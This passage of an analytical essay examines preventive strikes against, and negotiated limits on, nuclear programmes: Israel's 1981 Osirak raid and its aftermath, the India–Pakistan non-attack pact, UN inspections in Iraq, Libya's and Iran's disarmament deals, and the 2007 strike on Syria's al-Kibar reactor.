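Israel reported the raid to the UN Security Council the next day as an act of self-defence. The lawyer Tom Ruys sets out Israel's argument in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (2018). Israel said that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and was secretly planning to make bombs. It said it had to attack before the reactor was running, because a later attack would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel cited the *Caroline* case, but argued that nuclear weapons had broadened the idea of self-defence beyond what earlier lawyers had in mind.

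Israel acknowledged that Iraq could not have had a nuclear weapon before 1985. In 1981, Israel was about to lose a convenient opportunity to strike, but most states have never accepted that looser standard of imminence. Some of Israel's evidence was also weak. It had quoted Saddam as saying that the reactor was meant for use against Israel, but the quotation turned out to be taken out of context. Experts disagreed about how much danger a later strike would have posed to Baghdad.

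Begin defended the strike in less legal terms, saying that Saddam would have produced "his three, four, five bombs" and that there would have been another Holocaust. The policy he announced became known as the Begin doctrine. As The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* puts it, Israel "will not sit idly by and let an avowed enemy develop nuclear weapons".

The doctrine turned a single raid into a standing threat against any hostile state with a suspicious programme. It also made a state's relationship with Israel matter more than its compliance with the treaty. Many governments pointed out that Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had refused to join and probably had nuclear weapons.

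Begin also had a domestic reason to act. He faced an election three weeks after the raid, which his party won, and many people suspected he had timed it partly to impress voters. A government's fear can be real even if its leader also gains from acting on it, but the gain makes others less likely to believe him.

### Condemnation without much punishment

Every state that spoke in the UN debates condemned the raid, but their reasons differed. Britain found no "instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". China and Mexico took the stricter view that a state may defend itself only after an armed attack. The United States mainly objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Ruys concludes that states clearly rejected preventive self-defence but remained divided over whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

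France, which had sold Iraq the reactor and had a reputation to protect, insisted that it was for research only. The IAEA also had a reputation to protect, since Israel was saying publicly that the agency's inspections could not be trusted. Its director general, Sigvard Eklund, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no diversion of nuclear material, including at their most recent inspection in January 1981. The agency's board condemned Israel on 12 June. In September its general conference voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to condemn the strike as an "act of aggression". The conference also suspended technical aid to Israel.

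On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards. The resolution called on Israel not to repeat the attack and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, and it supported compensation for Iraq. It imposed no penalties, so the United States could vote for it without doing Israel much harm. In November the General Assembly passed a harsher resolution that called the raid aggression and asked all states to stop arming Israel. It passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions, and only Israel and the United States voted against it.

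Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz describe the reasoning behind these votes in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed that the United States condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", and President Reagan agreed. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a tougher response. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak*, a British diplomat overheard him say that Begin "must have lost control of his senses".

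The main American penalty was to suspend deliveries of F-16s while the administration reviewed the raid, because Israel was legally bound to use American aircraft against its neighbours only in legitimate self-defence. About a week after the attack, Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, told him that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law and should treat the matter as political. Deliveries resumed within a few months.

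The dispute at the IAEA lasted longer. The United States walked out of the agency in September 1982 to protest the general conference's rejection of the Israeli delegation's credentials, and returned in February 1983. Iraq never received compensation, and The New Arab's *Iraq prepares to launch first nuclear training reactor with China* reports that Iraqi legislators were still seeking it in 2019.

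The raid also did not lead to a wider war. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could hardly fight a second war at the same time, and no Arab state attacked Israel in response. Fuhrmann reports that Libya hoped to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but they missed.

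American opinion of the raid improved after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the American job easier. Years later Bill Clinton called the raid "a really good thing" in retrospect (Jeffrey Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). Officials in George W. Bush's administration also praised it.

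The inspectors' discovery proved that Saddam wanted a bomb, but it could not show that the raid had worked, because Iraq had built the programme largely after the raid. Israeli sources had themselves warned before the Gulf War that Iraq had launched a secret bomb programme after Israel bombed Osirak, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported.

### How Iraq responded

At the UN, Iraq called the raid a "clear-cut act of premeditated aggression". In private, according to the National Security Archive, Saddam also saw some benefit in it, because he thought it had won Iraq sympathy and brought condemnation on Israel. He believed Israel had attacked to draw attention away from its own secret weapons programme, and Iraqi officials suspected Iran of helping.

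After Israel's strike on the reactor, Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him to work on a bomb. Jafar recalled Saddam asking why Israel could have nuclear weapons while Iraq could not. Without a deterrent, Saddam said, "we will not be able to keep the Israelis' aggression at bay".

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists after the American invasion of 2003, and also drew on other new Iraqi sources. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she concludes that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". She found that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the raid was "directionless and disorganized". Scientists had no large facilities beyond the reach of inspectors and no steady direction from political leaders.

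Iraq now concentrated on enriching uranium, which it could do in ordinary-looking buildings. It spent several years on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, and also used large magnets to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Later it turned to centrifuges, using technology from West Germany. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise their factories and spread them out.

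Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, the complex Israel had bombed. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that this worried many of the staff, who remembered the raid.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because leaving would signal Iraq's intentions. According to one account that Reiter cites, he argued, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while scientists elsewhere worked on a bomb. Other governments had less reason to worry about the programme they could see and knew little about the growing secret programme.

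The size of that growth is uncertain. Reiter reports an increase from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, but he relies on Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called him a professional liar, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had co-written an article with him, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate his experiences.

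Other accounts give different figures. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* cites Hamza's estimate of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years. Sullivan's essay for the Modern War Institute mentions only a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha.

The estimate of $10 billion has some independent support. After the inspections, the *Physics Today* article *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program* valued the equipment and personnel that Iraq had used between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. That total covers ten years, so comparing it with the earlier $400 million exaggerates the growth if the $400 million covers a shorter period. The sources firmly establish only that a small, drifting effort became a very large one.

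By 1991, according to the same article, Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Its invasion of Kuwait in 1990 led to the war that interrupted the programme, and inspectors then dismantled what was left.

### Whether the raid cost Iraq time

Defenders of the raid argue that Saddam had already decided to get a bomb. Ramberg cites research by Hal Brands and David Palkki, who used records American forces captured after 2003. In private meetings between 1978 and 1981, Saddam repeatedly told his aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. These remarks are stronger evidence than his public boasts because he had no foreign audience to impress.

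It does not contradict Braut-Hegghammer's finding, because a ruler can want a bomb without having organised anyone to make it. She argues in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), that Iraq planned to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a larger reactor free from inspection. On this evidence, Israel was right that Saddam wanted a bomb but overestimated how close he was to getting one.

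Both kinds of evidence have limits. The recorded meetings show what Saddam wanted, but not what his scientists could have built. The scientists knew the technical work, but they were recalling it more than twenty years later, and some may have preferred to say that Israel had driven them to work on weapons.

Jeremy Tamsett is the best-known defender of the claim that the raid set Iraq back by years. In a 2004 article that Reiter discusses at length, he argued that the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium, which proved harder, and that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 shows that the raid worked. The CIA had also judged, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), that the raid was a significant setback, though it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was more difficult and time-consuming, but describes the raid's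 effects as mixed.

Reiter rejects Tamsett's conclusion. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's estimate. Reiter thinks inspectors would have stopped Iraq from making much. By 1991 Iraqi scientists had not fully worked out how to build the bomb itself, including the explosive lenses that compress its core. Iraq would therefore probably have had no weapon by then even without the strike.

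After the raid, France declined to rebuild Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay, and decided that any future fuel would be the less enriched Caramel. Tamsett credits the raid with this change. Reiter thinks it may have had more to do with François Mitterrand, who became president of France in May 1981 and favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports. If Reiter is right, a French refusal to sell might have achieved much of what Israel wanted without a strike.

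The raid's value to Israel depends largely on how soon Iraq would have started a secret programme without it. If Saddam would have started one within a year or two anyway, the raid deprived him of a reactor and did Israel little harm. But if inspections and poor organisation would have held Iraq back through most of the 1980s, the raid made a more dangerous programme start earlier. Reiter thinks it probably did, but the war with Iran would also have given Saddam a reason to want a bomb.

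Events in 1990 support both sides. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* describes how Iraq, after invading Kuwait, began a crash programme to make a weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Israel had been right that Saddam might break the rules in an emergency. But some of that fuel was French and had survived the raid, so Israel had destroyed the reactor but left Iraq with material it could use more quickly.

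### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

In 2011 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They included an attack if a state had used force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme in order to delay the target's acquisition of a bomb. They compared peacetime strikes with raids during wars between states.

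The wartime raids generally did worse. Attackers often missed, as Iran did in 1980, or did not know where the important sites were. During the Gulf War the United States damaged several Iraqi nuclear plants but left others untouched, partly because it did not know about them.

The earliest wartime raids were on a plant at Vemork in Norway that made heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Germany had occupied Norway in 1940 and depended on this plant for its nuclear research. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs damaged it early in 1943, and that November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

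Like the strike on Osirak, these raids were meant to destroy a vital part of a weapons programme long before it could produce a weapon. Yet nobody saw them as starting a conflict. Germany already knew that Britain was its enemy and learned little about British intentions from losing a factory. Iraq also regarded Israel as an enemy, but the two were not exchanging fire in June 1981. The Osirak raid therefore showed Iraq, and everyone watching, that Israel was willing to bomb another state in peacetime because of what that state might later build.

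Kreps and Fuhrmann found evidence that the peacetime attacks had delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. The sample is too small to support much more than that. Fuhrmann counts only two "bolt from the blue" raids, Israel's attacks on Osirak and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. A scholar who reassessed Osirak would therefore have to reconsider half of this evidence.

The two cases are also unusual. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked, and that neither was close to a weapon. States tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so these results may not apply to a programme with many sites. Estimating the delay also requires guessing how fast the programme would otherwise have advanced, which scholars disagree about in the case of Osirak.

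Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that delayed a weapon came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support and condemnation is most likely. An attacker that waits until others recognise the threat may find that the target has learned too much to be stopped. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear material can recover sooner and has a new reason to want a deterrent.

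Other governments also learned from Osirak. Reiter observes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all tried to disperse and hide their nuclear facilities after 1981, which made another strike like Israel's, carried out by eight bombers in two minutes, less likely to succeed.

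## Denial by consent or with Security Council authority, 1988 to 2018

One response to the Osirak raid was to hide nuclear plants. Another was the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Over the next thirty years, the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, Libya gave up its weapons programmes for better relations with the West, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear industry in return for sanctions relief. In the last three cases, those denying the capability could cite the Council's vote or the target's agreement, while Israel had neither in 1981.

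### The India–Pakistan agreement

After the Osirak raid, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, perhaps with Israeli help. It tried to deter an attack by threatening to reply in kind. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that at a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India also worried that the American F-16s Pakistan was acquiring might reach Indian reactors.

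In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, and Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials took three years to turn the promise into a treaty. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts, but India suspected Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspections, and Pakistan dropped the demand.

The treaty has only three articles, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces. Each state must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly" any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. This wording also covers helping a third country to attack, which was one of Pakistan's fears. The ban includes enrichment plants and applies equally to civilian and military sites. On 1 January each year, the two states exchange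 the latitude and longitude of their installations.

Nobody checks the lists, and Mehmood argues that each state may leave out sites it wants to keep secret. The only public lists, from 1999, give positions in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood estimates that this locates a site only to within three to six kilometres, which is too imprecise for aiming a bomb.

The two countries have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including after their war at Kargil in 1999 and India's air strike at Balakot in 2019. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that the agreement also held during the fighting of May 2025. They made their 35th exchange in January 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

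The agreement did not end Pakistan's fear of attack. Early on the morning of 28 May 1998, the day Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, its foreign ministry summoned the Indian envoy. The ministry cited intelligence reports of a coming attack on Pakistan's nuclear sites and warned India of the consequences. India replied that it would honour the agreement, and no attack came.

Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, thinks the agreement is mostly symbolic and that deterrence protects the sites. This is hard to disprove because neither state had bombed the other's nuclear facilities before 1988, and both have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998. Mehmood believes the agreement allowed both armed forces to spend less on air defence and keep it on lower alert, but concedes that outsiders cannot check either side's war plans.

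Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, attribute the agreement's survival to its narrow scope and to both sides' recognition that they are vulnerable. India proposed adding cities and economic targets in 1994 and 1998, but both attempts failed. Pakistan has much weaker conventional forces and relies partly on threatening such targets, so in 1994 it asked India to pull back troops and long-range weapons first, and India did not agree.

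India and Pakistan gave up preventive attacks on each other's nuclear sites, but each kept the programme the other feared. The terms were equal partly because neither had to surrender anything it had built. American officials had hoped in 1986 to add a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons, but that never happened.

### Resolution 687 and the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq received far less equal terms after its defeat in the Gulf War. In *Resolution 687 (1991)*, the UN Security Council made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq agreeing to disarm. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to issue binding orders. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission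 (UNSCOM), would deal with the rest. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

The Council also offered Iraq a reward in paragraph 22, which allowed other states to buy Iraq's oil and other exports again once Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

Iraq accepted the resolution three days later. In the Government of Iraq's *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991), the Spanish version of its acceptance letter, the foreign minister called the resolution an unprecedented assault on Iraqi sovereignty but wrote that Iraq had no alternative but to accept. He also complained that the Council had never enforced its 1981 call for Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. His complaint about double standards had some basis, since the Council described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction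 but ordered no other state in the region to disarm. Most governments accepted the inequality because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and had used chemical weapons.

A United Nations chronology records years of Iraqi resistance to inspections. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That September inspectors found documents about the nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to give the documents up. Until July 1995 Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm, where it said Kamel had hidden them.

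Military force also backed the inspections. In January 1993 Iraq stopped UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country and increased its military activity near Kuwait. The United States, Britain and France bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq let the flights resume.

Despite this obstruction, inspections destroyed much more than the Osirak raid had. UNSCOM (1998) reports that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. A year later, a UN panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated" (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

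Meanwhile, the promised end to sanctions had become doubtful. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Albright (1997), then US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said that Iraq had to comply with all the Council's resolutions and that Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful. The next day, the Government of Iraq quoted paragraph 22 in response, in its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997).

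Iraq had the stronger case, but only on its exports. Paragraph 22 tied the ban on those exports to the weapons clauses alone. Paragraph 21 let the Council consider Iraq's wider conduct before it lifted the ban on sales to Iraq. Albright did not distinguish between the two bans, and Saddam could reasonably conclude that the United States would keep the sanctions as long as he ruled.

According to Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, this left Iraq in a position where further revelations about its weapons made an end to sanctions less likely, but continued denials also kept sanctions in place. Iraq had secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and soon disbanded the programmes, according to a Belfer Center notice for a seminar on the same research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. Iraq had trouble proving this later because no inspectors had been present.

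### The spying charge

In October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave the country. It also closed its "presidential sites" to inspectors. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated special procedures for inspecting them, along with a promise that UNSCOM would respect Iraq's security, sovereignty and dignity. Inspectors entered all eight sites by early April. But in August Iraq stopped inspections altogether, and in December the United States and Britain bombed the country.

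Three weeks later American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam's security services, and that the intelligence had helped it choose targets for the December strikes. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. Officials told the Washington Post that the United States gave UNSCOM what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same organisations guarded both Saddam and the illicit weapons.

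That overlap also gave Saddam a reason to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons left, because an inspection good enough to find hidden missiles could also help his enemies find him.

In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. They used them to listen to Iraqi military communications, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, and did not tell UNSCOM. A White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

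Annan's spokesman had already warned in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) that the spying charges, if true, would damage the UN's disarmament work "in Iraq and elsewhere". He said the UN had only rumours of spying. The UN panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The Council went further and replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but the United States invaded the following March, before they had finished. It found no active programme.

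### Libya's bargain and how it ended

In December 2003, after nine months of secret negotiations with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but was still years from having a weapon. American aircraft took the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee early in 2004.

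President George W. Bush said that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Some American officials said the invasion of Iraq had frightened Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, into the deal. Others pointed out that Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. Gaddafi presented disarmament as his own decision and did not call it aggression.

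In February 2011 Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi. As his forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised states to use force to protect civilians. The United States, Britain and France began an air campaign, which NATO soon took over. The campaign helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi that October.

North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first air strikes on Libya that the United States had coaxed the country into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. The ministry presented this as proof that North Korea had been right to build up its military power.

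North Korea had obvious reasons to say this. It had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the 2011 war in Libya cannot explain why it built them. The war began with a rebellion, so it was not a continuation of the disarmament deal, and Libya might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept trying.

Still, the deal had left Gaddafi without the weapons that might have deterred the air campaign. The United States and Britain had promised him better relations but had made no binding commitment to leave him in power. Such a commitment would have been hard to keep once he threatened to crush a rebellion. Libya's surrender of equipment was almost irreversible, but Western goodwill depended on how later governments judged Gaddafi's behaviour.

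The comparison came up again in 2018, when John Bolton, the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament. A North Korean vice foreign minister said it was absurd to compare a state that had nuclear weapons with one that had only begun to develop them, and threatened to cancel a planned summit.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council repeatedly ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran called the orders illegal and installed thousands more centrifuges. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which let it continue enriching within limits. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent.

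| | Before the deals of 2013 and 2015 | Limit in the 2015 agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | enriching uranium | no enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and filled the core with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two to three months before.

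In return, the UN and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, and the United States stopped penalising most foreign companies for trading with Iran. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its oil exports roughly doubled. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran, and many European banks avoided business there because they feared other American penalties.

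IAEA inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment sites and monitored them with cameras, seals and electronic devices. They could also track uranium from the mines onward and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have needed a whole secret supply chain to cheat.

If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for access, and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter with the agency. If they could not, a commission of the seven states and the EU had seven days to decide, by five votes out of eight, what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. Iran, Russia and China together had only three votes, so they could not block a request that all the Western members supported. Critics thought the total of 24 days was long enough to hide small-scale work.

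The penalties for breaking the agreement were unequal. Any of the six powers could complain to the Security Council that Iran had seriously breached it. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that had complained could veto that vote. Iran had no comparable way to penalise the United States, and its main remedy was to stop observing the agreement's limits.

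In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that a future president could revoke a nuclear agreement "with the stroke of a pen". On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the main limits. Trump objected that these limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Israel, which had opposed the agreement from the start, welcomed his decision, while Britain, France and Germany regretted it.

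European governments tried to keep trade with Iran going, but their companies feared losing access to the American market. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent and had cut back inspectors' access. Mehmood notes that this faster enrichment led to Israeli and American threats of military action, which both states carried out in 2025.

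The withdrawal was the best evidence yet for Iranian opponents of the agreement, who had always said the United States would break its word. It also gave other governments a reason to doubt that accepting limits would make them safer, since Iran had passed its inspections and lost the promised benefits anyway. Defenders of the withdrawal could answer that an agreement with expiry dates had never settled the dispute. But a target has little reason to make concessions if the denier can demand more whenever it dislikes the terms.

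### What made limits easier to accept

Consent reduced the sense of aggression when the target could refuse. Iran had defied the Security Council for years before it negotiated, and its government then defended the agreement at home as recognition of its right to enrich uranium. Iraq's consent reduced the sense of aggression much less, because the alternative was more war. The Council's authority helped persuade third parties to enforce sanctions on Iraq, but by early 1999 Russia, France and China wanted the sanctions lifted.

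The benefits offered to Libya and Iran gave them a reason to cooperate, but were easier to withdraw than to earn. Iran protected itself better than Libya had, because it kept centrifuges and trained staff and could resume enrichment when the United States reimposed sanctions. A target that has studied Libya will want to keep a similar reserve, which a suspicious state seeking to deny it the capability will see as preparation for cheating.

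Inspection was the best substitute for force in these cases. In Iraq it led to the destruction of weapons that bombing had missed, and in Iran it gave other governments evidence for judging both states' claims. Inspection could reassure the target state only if the inspectors' information did not help an enemy attack that state, and American spying in Iraq made this harder to promise.

The agreement between India and Pakistan, which had equal terms for both sides, lasted longest. Each country could retaliate if the other broke it, and neither depended on the other for payment. Iran and Libya had no comparable leverage over the United States.

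## Secret strikes and sabotage: Syria in 2007 and Stuxnet

A state without its rival's consent or the Security Council's authority can still attack in secret, or attack openly and say nothing. Officials who favour this approach expect it to make retaliation less likely, because the target can ignore an unclaimed attack without looking weak. Israel followed this reasoning when it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. In the same period, according to later press reports, the United States and Israel were using malicious software called Stuxnet to break machines at an Iranian enrichment plant. Syria never struck back, while Iran probably did, though mostly in ways it could also deny.

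### The reactor at al-Kibar

In the early 2000s Syria began building a reactor in the desert at al-Kibar, near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor. Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, notes that North Korea helped build it and it was the same type as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium for weapons. Syria belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but never declared the reactor to the IAEA.

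According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), Israel confirmed its suspicions in March 2007, when agents of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied secret files from his computer. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but Bush refused. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. Keinon, in *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*, repeats Makovsky's figures of eight aircraft, 17 tons of explosives and between 10 and 36 workers killed.

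As part of the plan, Israel then said nothing publicly, and until March 2018 its military censor stopped Israeli media from reporting the country's role unless they cited foreign sources. The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* quotes Makovsky's account of psychologists who had profiled Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, for the Israeli army and advised that he might not retaliate if Israel avoided cornering him with a public claim of credit. Israeli officials called the leeway this gave him a "zone of denial".

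According to EBSCO's *Israeli Air Raid on Syria, September 6, 2007* (2021), Syria said the target had been an empty building and at first refused to let the IAEA inspect the site. Syria also cleared away the ruins and put up a new building there.

Because both governments were hiding the truth, outsiders had to guess. In February 2008 the American journalist Seymour Hersh reported that there was no evidence of nuclear activity at the site, and suggested Israel might have been sending a message to Iran or testing Syria's air defences. The United States published its evidence of a reactor two months later. In 2011 the IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor and referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

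The IAEA settled the matter only after Assad had fallen from power. Inspectors visited Deir ez-Zor in August 2026 and found cooling infrastructure "consistent with a nuclear reactor" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). They also found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods. The uranium had survived the raid, as Iraq's reactor fuel did in 1981. The agency's director general said that Syria had configured the reactor to produce material for possible use in weapons (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Israel had been right about the reactor, but third parties waited 19 years for an international body to confirm it.

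### Why Syria did not reply

Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, credits Israel's silence with preventing a war. In *The Begin Doctrine*, an essay for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, he argues that war was a more realistic danger in 2007 than after the Osirak raid in 1981. Iraq was already fighting Iran at the time of that raid, had no border with Israel and had no missiles that could reach it. Syria had a border with Israel, missiles and chemical weapons, and had gained confidence from the 2006 war between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Yet Assad did not respond with force, and because Israel had not claimed the attack, he did not even have to denounce it. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* reports that, according to documents released in 2018, Israel also kept the attack secret because it feared Syrian retaliation.

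This is a plausible account, but Assad had his own reason to keep quiet. He could not complain about losing a reactor without admitting that he had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saddam Hussein had no such problem in 1981, because Iraq had declared Osirak. Syria's forces were also much weaker than Israel's, so starting a war would have been dangerous whatever Israel said.

Syria also did not retaliate when the secret came out. The United States publicly described the raid after seven months, and Israel admitted it in 2018, during Syria's civil war. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* reports that Damascus said nothing even then. Israel's silence therefore probably mattered most in the first days and weeks, when a public boast might have pushed Assad to respond. Israel also chose silence because its experts thought it would work on Assad in particular,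 so his restraint is weak evidence of how a leader with nothing to hide would behave.

Other governments reacted far more mildly than in 1981. Chachko notes that few states condemned the raid and that even the Arab world was mostly silent. Israel's silence may not be the only reason, since much else had changed since 1981.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | France | North Korea |
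| Status at the IAEA | Declared and under inspection | Undeclared |
| Israel's public position | Claimed the raid and defended it as lawful | Silent until 2018 |
| United States | Surprised by the raid | Knew of the plan |
| Target's public position | Called the raid aggression | Denied having a reactor |
| Security Council | Condemned Israel unanimously | Held no debate |

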